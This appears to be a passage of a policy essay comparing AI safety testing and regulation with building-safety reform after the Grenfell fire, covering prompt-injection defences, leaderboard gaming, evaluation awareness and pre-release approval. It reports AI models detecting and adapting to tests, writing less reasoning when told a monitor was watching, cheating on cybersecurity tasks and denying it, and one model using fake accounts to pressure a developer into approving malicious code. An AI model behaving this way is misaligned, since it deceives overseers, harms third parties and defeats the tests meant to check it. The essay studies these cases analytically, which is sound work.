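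The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists Cline both as the deployer and among those harmed. Cline revoked the token the same day and issued a clean version. It also switched to a publishing method that can use short-lived credentials, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Least privilege comes close to meeting all four conditions for a known but unused safety technique. It would have removed much of the danger and taken little effort, and the sorting agent lacked it. Cline builds agents, so it very likely knew the principle, but there is no evidence that anybody there considered narrower permissions and rejected them.

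The token is a harder case. It still worked eight days after Khan's public warning, and Cline revoked it less than a day after the attack. But if Cline's staff believed they had already replaced every exposed token, they failed to check a safeguard rather than choosing to go without it.

### Are the defences too immature or too inconvenient?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that research on prompt injection is still maturing and that tight restrictions can make agents less useful. Its members sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to worry about inconvenience, but restrictions do limit what agents can do. An email assistant that can answer only approved contacts is safer, but it cannot reply to a new customer. Temporary access, granted for one task and then withdrawn, works badly for an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day.

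Detectors can also block harmless text. A newsletter about prompt injection may contain the same phrases as an attack, and blocking it makes the agent less useful without making it safer. Researchers have built NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing such phrases, to measure how often detectors make this mistake.

Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told US standards officials that people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. The Forum warns in its brief that this may create an "illusion of oversight". Asking users to confirm only payments, deletions and messages to strangers would probably protect them better than asking about every step.

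The argument that defences are immature applies mainly to the model's ability to tell ordinary text from commands. Adversa AI thinks no classifier does this reliably, so it advises companies to concentrate on outgoing data, the agent's access rights and irreversible actions. Sandboxes and access limits come from ordinary computer security and are much better understood. The Forum itself recommends firm limits outside the model because research on detecting injections is unfinished.

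How much usefulness an agent loses when its actions are restricted depends on its job. Cline's sorting agent would have lost little if it could only read reports and label them, while a general-purpose assistant might lose much of its value under similar limits. The Singapore companion report suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But handling 10,000 ordinary emails correctly is weak evidence that an agent will handle a hostile one safely, so deployers also need to test it with deliberate attacks before they loosen the limits.

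## When the AI model that is tested differs from the one people use

Testing an AI agent by attacking it before release helps only if the tested version behaves like the one customers will get. Before the Grenfell fire, manufacturers of building products won approval with test results that did not match what they sold.

Each of the four kinds of test gaming in building safety has a counterpart in AI, but not every counterpart is fraud. A company deceives people if it knowingly hides an important difference between the tested and released versions. If it publishes the difference, readers can allow for it, although many will never look. Sometimes a test goes wrong because somebody set it up badly.

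| Practice at Grenfell | AI counterpart | How open the company was |
|---|---|---|
| Altered test set-up | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a reasoning test in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. | The lower score on the standard set-up is public. |
| Result from another version of the product | Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in a public ranking and released a different one. | Meta labelled the entry "experimental" but did not make the difference clear. |
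| Selective disclosure | Companies tried many private versions in the same ranking and published the scores they chose. | Readers could not see the other scores. |
| System result sold as a product result | Anthropic runs safety tests on a model without all the safeguards that surround the public version. | Anthropic discloses this, and the difference usually counts against its product. |

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

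Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, and TechCrunch reported that it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

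Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena replied that it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters. LMArena then tightened its rules.

The closest parallel in the Grenfell case is the trial foam that passed a test for Kingspan in 2014 but never went on sale. Meta was more open than Kingspan, because the word "experimental" appeared beside the score. A careful reader could have guessed that the two versions differed, but not that they were 30 places apart in the ranking. Much less was at stake, though, because the ranking measures which answers people like. A business that picked Maverick because of it may have wasted money, but nobody had relied on the score as proof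 of safety.

### Picking the best of 27

Meta had also tested many other versions on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that LMArena let some companies enter several unnamed versions at once and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten between January and March. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

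Private testing has honest uses. Near the end of its work, a developer usually has to choose between several candidate models, perhaps one that writes better code and another that is better at conversation. But every score includes some luck, so a company that picks the model with the highest score is partly selecting for luck.

Suppose the 27 versions are equally good, and their measured scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, following the usual bell curve. Any one version then has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is much larger:

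1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.47, or 47%

On average, the highest of 27 such scores is about two standard deviations above the true value. A company that publishes only that score can therefore expect to gain about 20 points without improving its model. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of versions.

| Versions tested | Average gain from publishing only the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
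| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The first few extra entries bring most of the gain, so a limit of three would still leave an advantage of about eight points in this example. They also want LMArena to publish every score permanently, which would let readers account for the remaining advantage.

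The standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. The researchers secretly entered the same model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a company does nothing wrong if it picks the better version and then releases it.

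How much Meta gained is unknown, because the researchers never saw the scores of its private versions. Their simulations don't settle the question, because the summary of their results gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta that had its own models on the leaderboard.

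LMArena disputed the study. It said that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, that companies were free to submit more models, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. The last point is reasonable for a ranking meant to help people choose a product. But readers cannot tell how much of a high score might be luck unless they know how many versions the company tried.

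Arconic hid a bad result for a panel it went on selling. A company that discards 26 versions of a model and releases the 27th is practicing a milder form of selective disclosure, because the results it hides are mostly for versions nobody will use. Hiding them still makes the version it sells look better than it is.

### An adapted test and a worn-out test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which the player must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that this run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

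Both scores are genuine, but they measure the model in different set-ups. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. Claude led OpenAI's model by almost nine points when both used that set-up, but somebody who compared Claude's 79% with OpenAI's 100% would conclude that OpenAI was far ahead. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's model with similar supporting software may reasonably care more about the 100%. Celotex's customers could not choose which result to rely on, because the company hid the boards that helped its wall to pass.

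A test can also become misleading even if its set-up stays the same. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic checks to decide whether a model has solved each of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI, which helped create the test in 2024, announced in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. Many of the checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). These two faults are unlikely to cancel out exactly, because one model may have seen more of the problems than another.

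This could happen without anyone cheating, because the problems came from public code and developers train their models on enormous amounts of public text. Kingspan relied on an old result, whereas a company could run SWE-bench Verified today and still get a poor measure of its newest model. OpenAI at least gave up a benchmark it had promoted, while the British government kept Class 0 for 24 years after Raymond Connolly's experiments had exposed its weakness.

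### Safety tests on versions the public does not get

Scores for reasoning and programming mainly affect which product people buy. Differences between the tested model and the one people use matter more when the test is meant to show that a model is safe, and Anthropic has disclosed several such differences.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the previous release, it ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, although the public got Fable 5.1. Developers also commonly switch off a model's safeguards against misuse for hacking when they test how well it can hack.

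Celotex strengthened its wall for the test, but here the tested version has fewer safeguards than the one people use. Testing it shows roughly the worst case, which is what an attacker might obtain by getting past the extra safeguards, but it does not show how well those safeguards work.

A test of Mythos does not cover everything that a Fable user receives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the topic is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology. It would be a more serious mistake to treat a good result for Fable, with all its safeguards, as proof that Mythos is safe, much like applying a BS 8414 result to a wall with different panels from the one tested.

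A model can also change between testing and release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, often tests models before they are finished. UK AISI tested whether early snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also included a pre-release version of Claude among its four models.

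If the developer keeps training a model after giving testers a snapshot, the test results may not hold for the released version. But waiting for the final version would leave testers little time to find problems before release. Testing a snapshot is a sensible compromise if somebody repeats the most important tests on the final version. AISI states which version it tested, so readers can see how it differs from the released one.

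Sometimes there is no result for the new version. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI's results for Mythos 5 could not substitute for a test of Mythos 5.1, for the same reason that a test of Kingspan's old foam revealed little about the new foam.

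Other problems look like honest errors. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

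In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also admitted mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these mistakes made the model significantly more dangerous, but it considered the same standard of work inadequate for more capable models. A company that voluntarily discloses such mistakes is probably not trying to hide its testing problems, although it can only report the mistakes it has found.

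Even a careful test of the right version can miss worrying behaviour. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff began using it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company.

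### When the model notices the test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a foam board burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A test result can therefore be misleading even when the tested and released versions of a model are identical. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

Cars are a closer comparison than building materials. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

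Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to detect tests, but there is no sign that anyone deliberately did the same with the AI models discussed here. Models seem to become able to detect tests as they get better at working out what is going on in general. The effect on a test could be similar, but the developer is to blame only if it encourages the behaviour, or knows about it and presents the results as if the behaviour did not matter.

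Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In one later AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

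Anthropic tried to measure whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. Its investigators used interpretability tools to review transcripts from automated tests of behaviour. These tools examine a model's internal calculations and may detect awareness of a test that never appears in the model's text. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools had linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model.

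Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's report on the model. They are not comparable with AISI's 96%, because AISI used a different test and counted any run in which the model raised the question.

The same article criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because a model might only mention that a task looks artificial, or it might drop a harmful plan, and these have very different consequences for safety.

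An example with invented numbers shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not, and that it suspects a test in 96% of runs. The test would then give an average of:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.16%

If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave more than four times as often as the result suggested. If it behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, the 96% would make no difference. Developers could check for this effect by giving a model the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test, but removing every clue is difficult. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool replies can reveal a test.

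Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

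AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so mistaking the targets for simulations does not fully explain its behaviour.

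They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, since a model in ordinary use could also mistake a real customer's network for a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Better scores can't settle the question because either could produce them. Evidence from real use would help. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and inside the company, but monitoring has a similar weakness if the model can tell it is being watched.

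Models can also simply cheat on tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Such cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while awareness of a test can make it look safer.

### Has anyone falsified AI safety tests on the scale of Grenfell?

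None of these cases is comparable to Celotex hiding boards in a fire test, or to Arconic withholding a failed result from its certifier for years. The most misleading cases, Llama 4 and the private versions on LMArena, involved a ranking based on which answers people preferred. In the safety tests, the developers or AISI disclosed the differences between versions, and the tested version usually had fewer safeguards than the public one.

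But evidence of that kind might not be visible yet. Outsiders did not learn how much Arconic's staff had known until after the fire, when an inquiry obtained their emails. AI developers still control much of what outsiders can examine. When the testing organisation METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Such a review can find weak arguments but would probably miss a failed test that the company had left out.

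## Approval before use, named duty-holders and records: do these fixes transfer?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it had only the company's own account, much as the council inspectors at Grenfell had only the applicant's plans. After the fire, Dame Judith Hackitt's independent review recommended much tougher oversight of the riskiest buildings, which Parliament introduced in the Building Safety Act 2022. Anyone building or altering an English high-rise now needs a regulator's approval at set points, called gateways. Every occupied high-rise has an accountable person with a legal duty to manage its safety. Builders and owners must also keep a digital record of the building, known as the "golden thread".

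### How the gateways work

The Grenfell design team never settled how the outside wall would comply with the regulations, and nobody forced it to before the panels went up. A House of Lords debate in June 2026 raised two wider problems (Hansard, *The Building Safety Regulator*, 2026). Developers could change critical features after construction had started, and many could choose their own inspector, which gave inspectors a commercial reason to be lenient.

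The new rules generally cover buildings that contain at least two homes and are at least 18 metres tall or have at least seven storeys. They also cover hospitals and care homes of that height during design and construction. The first gateway, at the planning stage, is mainly a consultation. At gateway two, the applicant sends the detailed design to the Building Safety Regulator and may not start work until the regulator approves it. At gateway three, the regulator checks the finished work, and nobody may move into a new building until the regulator issues a certificate.

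A refurbishment like Grenfell's would now have to pass gateway two. A fire engineer reading the application would probably have asked the designers which route to compliance the wall followed, and they had no answer.

But the regulator still does not require a fire safety strategy, the document that Exova never finished. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that every gateway two application include one written by a registered fire engineer. The UK government first replied that the rules already required a strategy, then admitted in its *Progress report May 2026* (2026) that this was "not correct". Applicants have to supply plenty of other fire safety information, but a fire safety strategy has no agreed definition, and there are too few fire engineers to write them all.

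### Slow decisions and rising approval rates

The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. Some applicants waited more than 40 weeks (Parry, 2025, *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings*, Chartered Institute of Building). The table compares two periods of about 12 weeks in 2026, using Building Safety Regulator (2026) data for April to June and its later *Building control approval application data* (2026).

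| Type of work | Legal limit | Median approval time, April to June | Median approval time, 12 weeks to 1 November | Approval rate, April to June | Approval rate, 12 weeks to 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New high-rises and conversions | 12 weeks for new buildings | 22 weeks | 20 weeks | 89% | 95% |
| Repairs to unsafe outside walls | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks | 85% | 93% |
| Work inside existing high-rises | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks | 73% | 91% |

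Decisions have become much faster. The median decision time for new buildings was 43 weeks in the summer of 2025, when the approval rate was 39%, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). Decisions on wall repairs still take four times as long as the law allows, partly because the regulator is clearing old cases.

The approval rates leave out applications that the regulator returned as invalid or applicants withdrew. Between April and June, the regulator decided 237 applications for work inside existing buildings and approved 73% of them, or about 173. Another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. Including those, about 32% of the applications that left the system were approved (173 out of 536). For new buildings, the same calculation lowers the approval rate from 89% to 61%. An invalid application may lack only one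 document, and the applicant can try again, but the headline rate still makes the process look smoother than it is.

The regulator and the applicants both caused the delays. The regulator at first lost time borrowing specialists from other organisations for each case, and it gave applicants little guidance on what a good application contained. Parry also reports inconsistent decisions, and complaints from builders that case officers overlooked information because nobody had signposted it. Some applicants could not show how they had designed their building to avoid collapse, and others submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits.

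The government responded by reorganising the regulator. A new Innovation Unit began handling applications for new buildings in August 2025, and the regulator hired more of its own staff. In January 2026 the government moved it out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, and made it a separate body. Lord Young of Cookham noted in Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025) that the House of Commons had taken 12 minutes to consider this change. The government now plans to make it the single regulator for the whole construction industry, which requires a new act of Parliament, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

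### The housing complaint and the safety defence

Builders and many politicians complain that the gateways delay new homes. The peer who opened the June debate argued that long waits had threatened the viability of housebuilding in cities and left residents in dangerous buildings for longer. Leaseholders also needed the regulator's approval for minor renovations, which raised their costs and took up scarce safety specialists' time. The UK government conceded in May 2026 that "some aspects of the regime are not working as intended". It had been consulting since March on lighter rules for small jobs.

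In its defence, the regulator says that the building regulations have not changed, only the way it checks compliance. It also reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. The smoke example strongly supports this defence, because correcting a ventilation design on paper costs a builder far less than correcting it in a finished tower, and happens before anyone is exposed to smoke.

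The delays do not explain the whole shortage of new homes. Of the homes that had passed gateway two by November 2026, builders were working on 24,689 and had not started on 24,833. Some of the unstarted homes had probably been approved too recently for work to have begun, but high costs or weak demand may be holding up others.

Delaying wall repairs is itself a safety problem, because a family living behind combustible cladding is in danger until the repair is done. A regulator that approved every repair immediately would risk letting one bad wall replace another, but a 32-week review is justified only if it finds problems serious enough to outweigh the danger of waiting.

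Nobody can yet show that the gateways produce safer new buildings. By November, no new building that had passed gateway two had reached its final assessment at gateway three. The rise in approvals isn't clear evidence either. Applicants may have learned to submit better designs, especially since the regulator published a guide to common shortfalls in June, or political pressure may have made the regulator less strict. Site inspections and gateway three decisions should provide better evidence of which explanation is right.

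EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the government opened an independent review of the whole system on 7 December 2026, led by Professor Jennifer Rubin. Rubin will consider which buildings the rules should cover, how the gateways work and whether the costs are proportionate to the risk. The final report is due by September 2027.

### What AI laws require before release

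No law in California, New York or the European Union requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The main laws require developers to disclose how they manage risk.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they must do before or at release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Publish a report on each new model, including a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. |
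| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, on a definition close to California's | Publish a safety framework and follow it. |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. | Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce its large-scale risks. Developers that sign the code also give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on the model. |

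The New York legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to the Californian law. Under the EU's code, a developer must itself decide that the risks are acceptable before releasing a model. The European Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

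These laws also do not cover most of the failures in ordinary products. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's sexualised images fall outside that definition. The EU code goes further and lists harmful manipulation as a risk, along with weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI.

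### How little the safety frameworks promise

The American laws depend heavily on what developers choose to write in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

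The researchers then calculated that a company that copied the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice across the 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
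| Analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries without waiting for new science. In risk analysis, even the best practice is poor. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable definitions.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a company could be more careful in practice than on paper. They also took their standard from industries with decades of experience, so low scores were to be expected. But the comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, because it measures each developer only against commitments that a competitor has already made.

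Vague wording in a developer's safety framework matters more now that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company can break a promise to delay a release until it has fixed a certain problem, but it probably cannot break a statement that it "may consider" a delay. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, whereas a builder cannot make gateway two easier to pass by writing a weaker policy.

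### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote the most ambitious of these frameworks in February 2026, after the study scored it. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training or release if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and publishes regular risk reports.

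The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to act, and no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections on its own, particularly those against theft by well-resourced states.

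The first argument has some merit. The company's position resembles that of a company that adds a watermark when its rival does not, except that it could lose its place among the leading developers as well as some customers. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. The old commitment had helped get the classifiers into Claude Opus 4, but the company withdrew it when keeping it might have meant a long wait.

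Stelling and colleagues had already found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation. Anthropic did explain its changes, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for material changes to a framework. These explanations help the public follow changes, but they do not stop a company from removing a promise. A gateway would prevent that and also meet Anthropic's main objection, since competitors selling in the same market would have to wait too.

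### Would a gateway work for AI?

A tower stands for decades after one approval, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. If a regulator had spent 20 weeks reviewing Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 would have been ready before the review ended.

English building law has a partial answer to frequent changes. After gateway two, a builder needs the regulator's approval for a major change to the design but only has to give notice of many smaller ones. An AI regulator could similarly review new models fully and require only notice of routine updates. But the two can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked useful, and it would probably have been treated as routine.

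How easily a mistake can be undone also varies much more in AI than in construction. OpenAI restored the old ChatGPT in about a day, while fixing unsafe cladding takes years. The UK government reports that in July 2026 it was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings in England with unsafe cladding, and that owners had finished the repairs on only 39% of them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for open weights and weakest for a model on the developer's own servers, as long as somebody is watching for problems and is willing to withdraw it.

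A gateway at public release would also come too late for some dangers. Nobody lives in a tower before it is finished, but AI developers use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic noticed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview during that period. SB 53 does at least require frameworks to cover internal use.

The lack of agreed standards is the biggest obstacle. A building inspector can reject a ventilation system that fills the fire exits with smoke, because everyone agrees that exits must stay clear. People have not reached similar agreement on how much help with a dangerous experiment is too much for an AI system to give, or on which test would measure it. Even with established regulations, many English builders did not understand what the regulator wanted. An AI regulator without clear standards would probably either be slower and less consistent or approve whatever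 the developer submitted.

Approval before use would also need many people. Between April and June 2026, 152 Building Safety Regulator staff and 493 outsiders worked on applications, including 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals. Most of the people who know how to test the newest AI models work for the companies that make them.

A general approval system for AI would therefore be premature, but a narrow one could work now. Without deciding how safe is safe enough, a regulator can check facts such as whether the most important tests covered the version about to be released, whether the safeguards in the company's framework are switched on, and whether any test failed and what the company did about it. These checks could be done in days. A short, legally required delay before very capable open-weight models are released would also give outsiders time to test them. The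 regulator would still depend on honest test results, which raises the question of who should do the testing.

### Accountable persons

At Grenfell, several firms each assumed another was looking after fire safety. Under the 2022 act, the owner of the shared parts of an occupied high-rise, or whoever has to repair them, is an accountable person. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and outside walls is the principal accountable person and has extra duties. The client, the lead designer and the main contractor have separate duties during building work.

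The accountable person must assess the risks of structural failure and spreading fire, and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must also register the building, set up a complaints process for residents and prepare a safety case report, which explains why the building is safe enough to live in. The regulator's job includes checking that these duties are met and certifying existing buildings, as Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator* explains.

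Despite the name, an accountable person is often an organisation, such as a council or a housing association. The law makes clear whom the regulator should pursue, but inside a large landlord a dozen managers may still share the decision.

It is too early to say how well this reform works. The regulator publishes detailed figures on applications, but in November 2026 it was still only planning to publish its enforcement activity. The slow repair of cladding is a poor measure of the reform, because many of the buildings are 11 to 18 metres tall, outside the high-rise rules, and because owners have argued for years about who should pay.

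AI companies have very little like the named duty-holder in building safety. The EU's code calls for developers to define who is responsible for managing large-scale risks, and SB 53 requires frameworks to describe internal governance, but neither gives one person or body continuing responsibility for a particular product in use. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Most frameworks also did not specify clearly who had the final say on measures such as a pause, or who could veto that decision.

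Naming a duty-holder would transfer well to models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer keeps control of them, as a landlord does of a building. Each model could have a named executive who signs the release decision, receives reports of harm and has the power to withdraw the product. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, and such an executive would have had to explain in writing why the good ratings outweighed those doubts. The reform would cost little and doesn't depend on agreed technical standards.

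Naming a responsible person achieves nothing if that person doesn't do the job, as prosecutors allege of Will Power's registered inspector in Hong Kong. An executive responsible for every model and every update might end up signing releases without reviewing them. Assigning the duty is also much harder once a model leaves the developer's control. A company that runs an open-weight model can take responsibility for its own product but often cannot fix the model. For agents, the responsibility would have to be split among the builder, the deployer and others.

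### Safety cases when somebody is trying to break the system

The report that a principal accountable person writes is a form of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and some AI researchers want developers to write one for each powerful model.

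Stelling and colleagues describe the main kinds of argument a developer can make in a safety case: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent harm even if it were able, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Supporters like safety cases because these don't require a fixed list of standards. The developer has to explain why it believes the product is safe, and a reviewer can then challenge the weakest step.

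Safety cases had critics long before anyone applied them to AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who have to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when it is more useful to look for ways it could fail.

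The objection is stronger when the danger comes from someone who adapts. Engineers can estimate how often kitchens catch fire, but an attacker deliberately looks for the missing barrier. A safety case that covers 19 ways of misusing a model may be of little use if an attacker finds a twentieth. The model can also make the evidence unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it or hide what it can do.

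These problems weaken some arguments more than others. An argument that a model is unable to help with a weapon holds up fairly well if the tests brought out everything the model could do, because an attacker cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. Developers can support an argument about safeguards by paying skilled people to attack them, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, but a new method of attack can suddenly make the result out of date. The argument that a model is unlikely to try anything harmful is the weakest, because it relies most on behaviour that the model may change when it detects a test.

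A safety case is therefore useful as a document for others to criticise, but a poor basis for a certificate. It needs an expiry date, and the developer should have to revise it when somebody breaks a safeguard or the model gains new tools. Reviewers must also be able to find its flaws; the British Board of Agrément had documents on the Grenfell panels but lacked the expertise to judge them.

### The golden thread

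Before the Grenfell fire, a designer and a contractor could hold different information about the same wall, and the owner could have none of it. The golden thread, a digital record, is meant to give everyone the same accurate, up-to-date information. The client, designers and contractors build it during the project and hand it to the accountable person, who must keep it current. It should show what the designers intended, what the contractors installed and what has changed since.

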